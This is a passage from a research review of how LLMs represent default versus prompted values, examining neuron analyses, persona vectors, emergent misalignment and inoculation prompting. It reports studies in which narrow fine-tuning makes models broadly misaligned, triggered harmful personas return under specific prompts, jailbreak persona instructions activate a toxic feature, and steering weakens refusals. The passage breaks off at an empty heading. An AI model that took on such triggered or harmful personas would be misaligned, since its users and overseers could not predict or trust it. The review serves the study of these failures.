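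Each of the three groups covers 60 degrees of the plane, so they would be the same size if the projections pointed in all directions equally often. The surplus of shared neurons is therefore a real feature of the model's weights, but it might have little to do with values. Some directions in the residual stream probably receive more output than others from neurons of every kind, and a vector averaged from activations may well lean towards those directions. Counting the neurons within 30 degrees of the shared axis's negative direction would help to check this. If about as many neurons write against the shared axis as along it, the axis may simply be one of the directions that receive more output.

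The filter is also less selective than it sounds, because it keeps 15 per cent of neurons no matter how weakly they project onto the plane. In 3,584 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 2 per cent of its length in any given plane.

The larger problem is that the method can class neurons as shared even if none of them fires in both conditions. Suppose the default and prompted vectors have the same length and are 40 degrees apart. The shared axis then runs midway between them, 20 degrees from each. Suppose also that one set of neurons fires only in default answers and writes exactly along the default vector, while another fires only under an instruction and writes exactly along the prompted vector. All these neurons write within 30 degrees of the shared axis, so the method would class them all as shared.

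An angle of 40 degrees is realistic. Han and colleagues report that orthogonalisation removes 32 to 73 per cent of the prompted vectors' norm. If "norm" here means length, the angles between the paired vectors are about 16 to 43 degrees.

The "specific" labels are misleading in a different way. In the same example, a neuron that writes exactly along the default end of the contrast axis is called "default-specific" because it pushes the stream towards the default vector and slightly away from the prompted one, but it could fire just as often with an instruction as without one.

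Unequal lengths would distort the labels further, because the shared axis lies closer to the longer vector. If the prompted vector were twice as long as the default one, the shared axis would be about 7 degrees from the prompted vector and 33 degrees from the default vector. A neuron writing exactly along the prompted vector would then be labeled shared, while one writing exactly along the default vector would get no label.

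The counts therefore add little to what the angle between the two vectors already shows. They could come from a single set of neurons used in both conditions or from two separate sets that write in similar directions.

### Amplifying groups of neurons

To test whether the neurons affect value expression, Han and colleagues multiplied the activations of each group by a constant and gave the models the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The constant was 7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 for the other two models. The table shows the average change in score across the ten values and five languages.

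| Model | Shared | Prompted-specific | Default-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.44 | +0.86 | +0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.72 | +0.64 | +0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.44 | −0.37 | −0.44 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, shared neurons have the largest effect in every language, and default-specific neurons have almost none in English (+0.03). The ranking is much less clear in Llama, where prompted-specific neurons have a slightly larger effect than shared ones in Spanish, French and Korean. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, all three groups raise English scores by 0.34 to 0.39 but reduce scores in the other four languages, most of all in Korean. Steering this model with value vectors also gave unreliable results, so its neuron results probably reflect the model's fragility more than the role of its neurons.

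Shared neurons may have a larger effect simply because there are more of them. Han and colleagues amplify whole groups of neurons, and their description of the experiment does not mention matching the groups for size, which can matter a great deal. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* proposes NeVA, a method that edits a chosen fraction of neurons. Raising that fraction from 1 to 5 per cent, at the same editing strength, increases the share of answers expressing the value Achievement from 33 to 64 per cent.

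A fairer comparison would amplify the same number of neurons from each of the three groups. Han and colleagues fix the number at 100 in a different experiment, which compares ways of selecting neurons, so they could do the same here. Equal numbers might still not be enough, because neurons differ in how strongly they fire and in the size of their output weights. Matching the total change each group makes to the residual stream would be better still.

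The amplification results are also not very independent of the vector steering results. If many neurons write along the shared axis, amplifying them moves the activations along that axis, much as adding a vector would. The steering experiments had already shown that moving activations along either value vector raises scores.

Amplifying the prompted-specific neurons raised questionnaire scores in the two larger models, even though the questionnaire doesn't instruct the model to hold a value. Multiplying an activation of zero has no effect, so at least some of these neurons must fire without a value instruction. This counts against treating them as a separate system that only an instruction switches on. However, the questionnaire's items describe people with particular values, and these descriptions might activate some of the same neurons as a value prompt.

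Disabling the neurons would be more informative than amplifying them. If disabling the shared group weakened both default and prompted expression, but disabling the same number of other neurons did not, the case for shared components would be much stronger.

### What the neurons respond to

Han and colleagues also used an automated method to identify what individual neurons respond to. In such methods, a language model reads passages on which a neuron fires strongly and describes what the passages have in common. This part of their neuron analysis deals most directly with when neurons fire.

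Some of the neuron descriptions fit their value labels well. Shared neurons for Security respond to institutional risk and safety, and those for Universalism respond to social ideals and collective welfare. Default-specific neurons for Achievement respond to personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even in text that doesn't mention achievement.

According to Han and colleagues, prompted-specific neurons respond more to explicit definitions of a value and to its typical keywords. Their example is a set of Security neurons that respond to words such as "warning" and "threat". This example doesn't fit the claim very well. The standard definition of Security in the prompts mentions safety, harmony and stability and contains neither word, although some reworded definitions may. A neuron that detects threats would also help the model give cautious advice by default.

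Only a small minority of neurons have such descriptions. With the 1 per cent filter, 8.7 per cent of the selected neurons had an identifiable meaning related to values, and with the 30 per cent filter, 5.0 per cent did. Han and colleagues take the similarity of these figures as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the threshold. But it also suggests that the length of a neuron's projection is a poor guide to its meaning, since otherwise the top 1 per cent should contain a far higher share of value-related neurons than the top 30 per cent.

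The remaining neurons could still contribute to value expression. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a value may depend on the combined activity of many neurons that have no clear meaning individually. But with figures this low, a handful of well-described neurons can't represent the whole group. Knowing how often the same method finds value-related meanings in randomly chosen neurons would also help.

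### Selecting neurons by when they fire

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce ValueLocate, a method that compares how strongly neurons fire for opposite sides of a value dimension and selects those with large differences. To apply it, they built ValueInsight, a dataset that expresses four broad dimensions of Schwartz's theory through everyday behaviour. They report that manipulating the selected neurons changed the model's value orientation.

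This approach avoids the main weakness of selecting neurons by their output weights, because a neuron whose firing never changes can't qualify. But a neuron can qualify even if its output has nothing to do with the value, because its firing may change only with the topic or wording of the two sets of texts. The manipulation matters because it shows that the selected neurons do affect value expression.

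ValueLocate alone can't show whether default and prompted expression share neurons. Han and colleagues describe it as a study of prompted values, since it uses system prompts to make the model express them. A direct test would measure Δ*m*<sub>*i*</sub> for every neuron in both default and prompted answers, then multiply each result by the projection of the neuron's output weights onto the corresponding value vector to get the neuron's contribution in each condition. If the same neurons make the largest contributions in both conditions, the conditions share components. If the rankings have little in common, the two vectors are similar for some other reason.

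Han and colleagues already have the sorted answers this test requires, so running it would only require recording neuron activations. The test would not show whether the neurons fire for the same reasons in both conditions.

### Editing one value without disturbing the others

Like the method of Han and colleagues, NeVA selects neurons by their output weights. It trains a probe to detect the value, then keeps the neurons whose output weights have the strongest cosine similarity, positive or negative, to the probe's direction. Unlike the projection method, cosine similarity does not favor neurons with large output weights.

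The editing rule also takes the sign of each activation into account. In the Llama and Qwen models that NeVA edits, a neuron can fire negatively, in which case it pushes the stream in the opposite direction to its output weights. NeVA changes an activation *m* to

*m*′ = *m*(1 + sign(*m*) · sign(*s*) · β)

where *s* is the cosine similarity and β is the editing strength. With β at 0.9, a neuron that points towards the value and fires at 2 goes up to 3.8. If it fires at −2, NeVA reduces its opposition to the value by moving it to −0.2. Multiplying every activation by 7 would instead turn −2 into −14 and push the model harder away from the value. Some of the neurons that Han and colleagues amplified may have worked against the value in this way.

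Editing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons left NeVA's main test model close to its usual behaviour, so the direction of a neuron's output weights is a useful guide to its effect. However, random neurons are a fairly weak control because their outputs point in many directions and partly cancel out. A stricter control would use neurons whose outputs all point in the same unrelated direction.

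*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* also measures value leakage, which is how much a value rises when a different value is edited, divided by how much it rises when edited directly. Suppose that editing for Power raises the share of answers expressing Power by 40 percentage points, and that editing for Achievement raises it by 16 points. The leakage from Achievement to Power is then 16/40, or 0.4. Averaged over all pairs of values, leakage was 0.402 for NeVA and 0.673 for ConVA, an earlier method that adds a whole value vector.

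Part of NeVA's advantage may come from the ratio's denominator, which is the gain from targeting a value directly and is larger for NeVA. ConVA raised the share of answers expressing Achievement from 6 to 28 per cent, while NeVA raised it to 52 per cent. If editing for some other value raised Achievement by 15 points under both methods, the ratio would be 0.68 for ConVA and 0.33 for NeVA, although the side effect is the same. The measure also counts only increases as leakage, so it misses the suppression of opposing values that Schwartz's circle would predict.

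Most of NeVA's remaining leakage stays within the same higher-order group, for example between Power and Achievement, so values that are close on the circle probably share some neurons or have neurons that write in similar directions. Even if default and prompted expression share neurons, some of those neurons may serve a whole family of values. A test for Security should therefore check whether the shared neurons distinguish Security from Conformity and Tradition.

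### Attention heads for instructions and examples

No published study appears to compare the attention heads behind default and prompted Schwartz values. The closest evidence is about simple tasks. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares instructions with examples as ways of telling a model what to do, using 50 tasks that include translating words, finding antonyms and forming plurals. To get the capital of Egypt, for instance, one prompt gives the instruction "Map a country to its capital city", and the other gives examples such as Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris.

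To find out which heads matter, they first averaged each head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then ran the model on prompts that didn't convey the task. In prompts with examples, they shuffled the answers. In prompts with instructions, they replaced the instructions with random tokens, text from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks. During these runs, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from the successful prompts. A head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

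Davidson and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the highest scores for each type of prompt. Instructions and examples shared 7 of these heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The team concludes that the two types of prompt use mostly different heads. But the overlap is far above chance. The smaller models have 672 heads and the larger ones 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average.

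Comparing only the top 20 heads in each set can make the sets look more different than they are. A head that ranks 18th for examples and 23rd for instructions does not count as shared, although it matters almost equally for both. This is a particular concern for instructions because their effect is spread over more heads and their top heads have lower scores. But the top heads for instructions changed little with instruction length or the type of uninformative text, so random error probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the sets.

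Davidson and colleagues also find that the heads for instructions are more useful with examples than the heads for examples are with instructions. The table shows the average increase in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points, for the two instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Heads selected for | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | examples | 2.56 | 0.27 |
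| | instructions | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| | instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The asymmetry holds in percentage points (0.41 against 0.27, and 0.37 against 0.19), but it reverses when each effect is expressed as a share of the best heads' effect for the same type of prompt. In the smaller model, the instruction heads achieve 16 per cent of the best heads' effect with examples, and the example heads achieve 37 per cent with instructions. In the larger model, the figures are 25 and 28 per cent. The base versions of both models show the same reversal.

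A second experiment supports the original conclusion better. Davidson and colleagues sum the average outputs of the top heads into a "function vector", which can induce the task when added to the residual stream. Vectors built from the instruction heads' outputs on examples mostly worked better than vectors built from the example heads' outputs on instructions. The asymmetry may therefore be real, but the head scores alone don't establish it.

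Adding both the instruction and example vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the improvement comes from adding a larger vector.

### From tasks to values

The shared heads tended to be in later layers, which is perhaps the most relevant result for values. Their outputs for instructions and examples also became more similar in later layers. This is what one would expect if a model has to read an instruction and a list of examples differently but can use the same mechanisms to carry out the task once it has identified it.

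Function vectors extracted from instructions work less well in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. But when Davidson and colleagues added vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models, accuracy rose substantially in three of them, though not in the Llama-3.2 models. Those three base models could already use the vectors, even though they were worse at producing them from an instruction. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have improved models' ability to produce the vectors more than their ability to use them.

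Value prompts might work similarly, with special heads that process "You value Security" and pass the result to a representation that default answers also use. This would fit the hypothesis of a common representation with a separate part for following instructions. The best steering layers in Qwen2.5-7B also give this hypothesis weak support. For nine of the ten values, the best layers for the default and prompted vectors are at most two apart, although for Security they are layers 8 and 14. The support is weak because middle layers are often best for steering any concept.

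The analogy with tasks has limits. Instructions and examples are both prompts, so in both cases heads must bring information about the task from earlier text. A default value needs no such information, so there is even less reason to expect it to share early heads with a prompted value. The tasks also have one correct answer, usually a single word, while a value affects choices throughout a long reply. Davidson and colleagues point out that their method could have missed a common representation, and they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

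## Evidence from training: whether learned traits use the directions that prompts reveal

Researchers can also train a trait into a model and check whether it appears along a direction they found by prompting. These experiments give fairly good evidence that trained and prompted traits share some representations. Most of the traits tested are narrow, such as malice and sycophancy, and they only partly overlap with broad values. In other experiments, researchers prompt the model to show the trait during training, which often stops the model from learning it as a default. But that could happen even if prompts and training worked through separate mechanisms.

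Suppose a researcher finds a direction for flattery by prompting a model, then fine-tunes the model on a fairly small dataset of flattering answers. If the model's activations now lie further along that direction without a prompt for flattery, the training and the direction are correlated, but this might only be because the model now writes flattering words. If removing the direction makes the fine-tuned model flatter less, the trained trait depends on a representation that prompts also activate. The trained and prompted traits also share a cause only if the same neurons and attention heads write to that direction in both cases, which researchers have rarely checked for trained traits.

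### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a 2025 paper of that name. To compute one, they prompt a model to show a trait, then prompt it to suppress the trait, and subtract the second average activation from the first. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Both averages come from prompted answers, so a persona vector resembles a prompted value vector more than a default one.

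Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on narrow datasets. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the prompt-derived vectors predicted the personality changes that fine-tuning caused. Adding a vector induced the harmful behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. The prediction is a correlation, but the steering results support a shared representation. They aren't conclusive, because subtracting a vector is a weaker test than removing its direction. *Where is the Mind?* describes persona vectors as the mechanistic basis of emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that training on insecure code can cause, but steering alone can't establish this.

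The same paper offers a reason why training might use these directions. Learning only to write insecure code requires a specific change to the model. Shifting the model towards an "evil" persona also makes insecure code more likely, and it reduces the training error faster because the direction already exists. The broader harmful behaviour would then be a side effect of this faster way to reduce the error.

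Chen and colleagues also propose preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector while the model trains on flawed data and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, training should need to change the model less. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audited this method in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. Fine-tuning on trait data raised trait expression from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. Preventative steering kept the text coherent but only partly suppressed the trait.

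If training moved a model only along the prompt-derived direction, a strong enough push along that direction during training should have prevented most of the change. The partial result suggests that training also moves the model along other directions, although a badly chosen layer or strength could also explain it. Each result comes from a single run, and the layers for Qwen2.5-14B were scaled from those of the 7B model. The audit also steered the original models at inference time and brought trait expression below 6 per cent, nearly always without much loss of coherence. Because it used the original models, this result can't show whether the vectors control a trait learned in training.

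A vector extracted from prompts can encode more than the trait it is named after. Steering along the delta direction weakened refusals, and persona vectors also seem partly entangled with refusal. Preventative steering mostly made models safer in the audit, but steering Llama against sycophancy did not make it safer.

*Personality Vector* (2025) compares prompting and training more directly. It gives the same Big Five questionnaire to a model instructed to have a personality and to a model fine-tuned to have that personality. The cosine similarity between the two models' activations exceeded 0.90 at every layer. This is weaker evidence for sharing than it appears, because raw activations also contain everything the two models have in common, including the question itself.

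Suppose the question contributes 10 units to both activations, the prompt adds 3 units in one direction, and training adds 3 units in a perpendicular direction. The activations are then (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3), and their cosine similarity is 0.92 even though prompting and training changed the model in unrelated ways. Subtracting the original model's activation from both would leave only the changes, which are what we need to compare.

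Prompts also fail to reveal some directions that models can use. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit open-weight models and found traits for which the standard prompt-based method could not extract a vector. In such cases, a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover the missing direction, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning.

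### From trained models back to prompts

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from trained models instead. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. To find what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in activation space.

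Wang and colleagues compared the average activity of 2.1 million features on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning. They took 1,000 features whose activity had increased, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding these features made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting them reduced harmful answers in the fine-tuned models.

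The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. It also fires strongly on jailbreak instructions to adopt a persona. In a collection of user conversations, three features related to sarcasm fire most strongly on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Wang and colleagues selected the features for their effect on misalignment, so it isn't surprising that the features steer it. They didn't select for features that respond to prompts, so the response to persona instructions is more informative.

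This is some of the best evidence that training and prompting share a representation, though it is stronger for training. Subtracting the features weakens the trained behaviour, but the evidence from prompts shows only that the features activate. To complete the comparison, researchers would need to subtract the toxic persona feature while a prompt asks for a toxic character.

The trained behaviour also involves more than one persona. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which other features could produce. Each training dataset produced a different mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature's effect matched any of them. A single prompt-derived direction would have missed some of this variety.

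Reinforcement learning gave a similar result with much less information. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates complete answers, often written by a model prompted to be wrong, so training might copy the effects of that prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a score for its own answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that such a limited signal could have this effect because the model already had a suitable representation.

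One weakness of this method is that a feature might become more active because the training data are about cars or medicine, rather than because the advice is wrong. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the subject cancel out. Wang and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by checking that the toxic persona feature separated models trained on wrong advice from those trained on correct advice.

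The other weakness is that features taken from a misaligned model might describe the result of training without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, then testing whether they matter by using random sets of the same size as controls. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that vectors extracted early in pre-training generally still steered the final instruction-tuned models in both OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B, which supports the idea that such directions form early. These findings fit Marks and colleagues' argument that post-training reuses characters a model has already learned, but they don't show whether the model also reuses the same components.

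*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep personas distinct. The Assistant's shift towards a harmful character would then be only one effect of the training. The paper suggests testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original questionnaire answers under many persona prompts. If the Assistant still became harmful, that would show the shift can occur without a general collapse. If harmful training always disturbed the prompted personas too, that would be evidence that training and prompting rely on some of the same mechanisms, but not that they use one direction in the same way.

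### The default Assistant among prompted roles

*The Assistant Axis* examines the character that companies have already trained into their models, rather than training in a new trait. The research team prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, while answering 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that a judge model classified as role-playing. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differ most.

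In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. The trained default Assistant was close to the prompted roles at the evaluator end. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from that edge. On the other nine leading components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest edge, well inside the range of the roles.

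Steering experiments give this map some causal support. Pushing models slightly away from the Assistant end made them more likely to drop their identity as an AI and fully take on a prompted role. So the direction that locates the trained character also affects how far a prompt can change that character.

The map shows only part of the default, because projecting it onto directions computed from prompted roles discards everything those directions don't cover. These directions account for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary Assistant conversations. Much of the remainder probably reflects subject matter and grammar, but some of it might be specific to the trained Assistant. The results therefore support a partly shared representation, but they can't show that the default is just another role.

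For steering, the team mostly used the default activation minus the average of the role activations, a slightly different direction from the main component. Because every role had a role instruction and the default did not, this direction could include the effect of having any role instruction. The main component doesn't have this problem because the team computed it only from prompted roles. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.71, so up to about half of the steering direction's squared length could lie outside the main component.

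The team also found nearly identical components in the base version of Gemma, before any instruction tuning. They take this as a sign that the dimensions of character come from pre-training. But they gave the base model answers that the instruction-tuned version had written, so some of the similarity could come from processing the same words.

### Supplying a trait by prompt during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add a prompt requesting an unwanted trait to the training examples and leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested this on maths problems with Spanish answers in capital letters. Without an added prompt, GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals.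 When they included a prompt about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals.

The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also inoculated models against emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced harmful answers after training on insecure code, cheating at tasks, and unusual tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. A placebo prompt that mentioned code but not errors gave no protection, so the prompt has to describe the trait.

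Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves training with less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The standard training rule makes this precise. Suppose the model gives probability *p* to the next token in a training answer. The size of the push on that token's score is

1 − *p*

If *p* is 0.05 without a prompt, the push is 0.95. If the prompt raises *p* to 0.90, the push falls to 0.10, so training changes the model much less.

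Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this explanation. The more strongly a prompt brought out a trait in the original model, the better it tended to work as an inoculation. They also tested a simple theory in a toy setting. Let *T* be the level of the trait in the training answers, and *T*<sub>*s*</sub> the level that the model shows under the inoculation prompt before training. Under that prompt, training should then change the trait by about *T* − *T*<sub>*s*</sub>. Without the prompt, the change should be a fraction *k* of that:

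Δ ≈ *k*(*T* − *T*<sub>*s*</sub>)

If the training answers score 8 for playfulness, the prompted model scores 7 and *k* is 0.5, the model's default playfulness should rise by 0.5. If a stronger prompt raises the model's score to 9 before training, the default should fall by 0.5. Wichers and colleagues observed a case of this "over-inoculation". They regard a constant *k* as the theory's strongest assumption, and some of their results went against the expected pattern.

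The Spanish experiment is hardly any evidence for a shared representation, because a prompt can replace training without using the same mechanism. How strongly training pushes a token's score depends only on the probability *p*. Suppose one mechanism follows instructions to write Spanish and another stores a habit of writing it. If an instruction activates only the first, Spanish words become likely, so training does little to strengthen the second.

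The experiment on unusual tastes is somewhat better evidence. Training on harmless answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, makes models broadly misaligned, and a prompt about malice counteracts this. The prompt and the answers share almost no wording. Tan and colleagues propose that the model associates the strange tastes with malice and that the prompt accounts for that malice. If so, the model must associate the prompt and the tastes with a similar kind of character.

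In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when the system prompt called it Alice, and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using "You are Bob" as the system prompt during this second stage inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. The word "Bob" has nothing to do with Spanish, so the prompt must have worked through what the model had learned about Bob. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. The surprise explanation would account for this if the name Alice brought out capitals less reliably than the explicit instruction did.

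### When the suppressed trait returns

Inoculated models often still learn the trait but express it only in some contexts. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that their inoculated GPT-4.1 models also gave harmful answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor models trained on secure code did this, so training had changed the effect of a harmless prompt.

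They also trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions and the tests asked for answers in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, the models said their name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten models. But when they put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100 per cent.

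Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, although the effect varied greatly between training runs. When training used a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that one. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that prompting and training are interchangeable ways of increasing a trait, because training also teaches a model when to express it.

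If surprise drives the learning, a model trained with an inoculation prompt should learn less misalignment when the training answers are ones it would have given anyway. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written under the inoculation prompt by either GPT-4.1 itself or Qwen3-32B. When tested with the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. This supports the surprise explanation, though 11.6 per cent is high for training on text the model had written itself. One reason might be that the experimenters discarded every answer containing a word beginning with "a", to ensure the model had something to learn.

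Traits can also become conditional without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Measuring a model's defaults with an empty system prompt can therefore miss some of the traits it learned in training.

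This may also explain why the toxic persona feature in Wang and colleagues' study became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed the misalignment test. Dubiński and colleagues found that a similarly small share of insecure code made models misaligned when they had to answer in a code-like format. The feature may have reflected a trait that the standard questions did not bring out. The two studies mixed their data differently, so this is only a possibility.

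Wang and colleagues also restored a misaligned model to almost normal behaviour with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this kind of repair may be incomplete. After training on 10,000 benign examples, their GPT-4o model was almost never misaligned on standard questions. With a coding prompt, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, which is low but about ten times the rate without the prompt.

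Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked why some prompts bring a trait back and others don't. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models against misalignment from five kinds of bad advice, and against writing in capitals. For each test prompt, they recorded the activation just before the answer began and measured its similarity to the average activation on the inoculated training examples. They then correlated how often the trait returned with this similarity and, separately, with how similar the test prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt.

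| Trait and model | Correlation with internal similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Internal similarity is clearly a better predictor than text similarity, but the results for capitals are less impressive than they look. A prompt that forbids capitals is about much the same subject as one that requests them, which may be why text similarity predicts so poorly. In the 7B model, the best internal measurement came from layer 27 of 28. At that layer, the activation largely reflects which token the model is about to write, so it may already contain the choice between "THE" and "The".

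For misalignment, the best layer in the 7B model was layer 16, where this is less of a concern. However, some of the test prompts ask directly for bad advice. These prompts would resemble the malicious training prompt and could produce harmful answers even in a model with no harmful training. Subtracting the original model's rate of harmful answers for each prompt would separate this effect from the return of a trained trait. Kwon and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

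*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the typed inoculation prompt with a new, learned token to stop traits from returning. In one Qwen model, none of 1,040 typed system prompts produced the same internal state as this token. A model can therefore tie a trained trait to a state that ordinary prompts don't seem to reach. But in one coding task, typed descriptions of cheating still brought the trait back in two of three models. The method also failed in another task, where the learned token acted as an instruction to be mean, even in models without the harmful training.

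Other attempts have also had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation between pre-training and post-training, using a special "quarantine" token. Adding the token to a test prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. Prompts that negated the token often still caused misalignment, so the trigger seems to be the token more than its meaning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves the inoculation prompt out of some training examples. This reduced unwanted traits on average across six set-ups, but using a single neutral prompt for those examples made things worse when the trait was a poetic style.

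### From character traits to values

These studies are relevant to values only if persona vectors and value vectors are at least partly similar. Han and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2.5-7B, using persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness. The table shows the cosine similarities.

| Persona vector | Value vector | Prompted | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Benevolence | 0.42 | 0.31 |
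| | Power | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Forgiveness | Benevolence | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| | Power | 0.09 | −0.21 |

Both persona vectors are closer to Benevolence than to Power, as expected. The similarity of 0.31 between altruism and default Benevolence is the most useful figure because it links a default vector to a direction that comes entirely from prompts. This supports a partly shared representation, but only geometrically, because the comparison involves no intervention.

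Han and colleagues think the prompted value vectors are closer to the persona vectors because both come from prompts. The figures for Power support this. The prompted vector's similarity with altruism is higher than the default vector's by 0.11 for Benevolence and by 0.20 for Power. For forgiveness, the increases are 0.02 and 0.30. If prompting only made each value clearer, the prompted Power vector should have moved away from altruism and forgiveness. Prompted vectors probably contain something common to prompted characters in general, which would also fit the finding that the ten differences between prompted and default vectors are similar to one another.

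The overlap is modest. The altruism direction accounts for about 10 per cent of the default Benevolence vector's squared length (cosine similarity 0.31) and about 18 per cent of the prompted vector's (0.42). Even if training for altruism moved a model exactly along the altruism vector, that would leave most of either Benevolence vector unexplained. The remainder could include helpfulness towards friends and family, loyalty, or the topics of the questions used to derive the vector.

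Sycophancy and malice are also easier to test than values. A model either agrees with a wrong claim or corrects it, and most harmful answers are easy to recognise. A value such as security competes with other goals in almost every decision, and a cautious answer about a job may look different from one about a holiday. Training for such a value would have to change many kinds of judgement, and a single direction might not cover them all.

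Even narrow directions can fail outside the setting where researchers found them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors extracted with prompts about style. Their effects dropped significantly when the model had to write summaries or emails, and combining up to four vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent. This kind of failure would matter even more for values, which are supposed to guide behaviour across situations.

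*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* gives more reason to expect some carry-over. In both models it examined, the traits that came naturally appeared to follow what training had encouraged. When the models acted as clinicians, what came naturally matched expert views of what is desirable for 16 of 17 traits. These traits cover more than malice or flattery, but the match is only a correlation and doesn't show that training installed them along the directions that prompts reveal. The paper also leaves open whether its map of traits would still hold after further fine-tuning.

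## Prompting, steering and training compared as ways to set values

A developer who wants a model to favour security can prompt for it, steer towards it or train it in. In the broadest comparison of these methods, prompts have the strongest effect, but trained characters hold up better when a user tells the model to drop them. These results alone don't reveal the mechanism. A prompt and a trained disposition could act through the same neurons and still differ in strength and durability, because a user can override a prompt more easily than a change in the weights.

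### Strength

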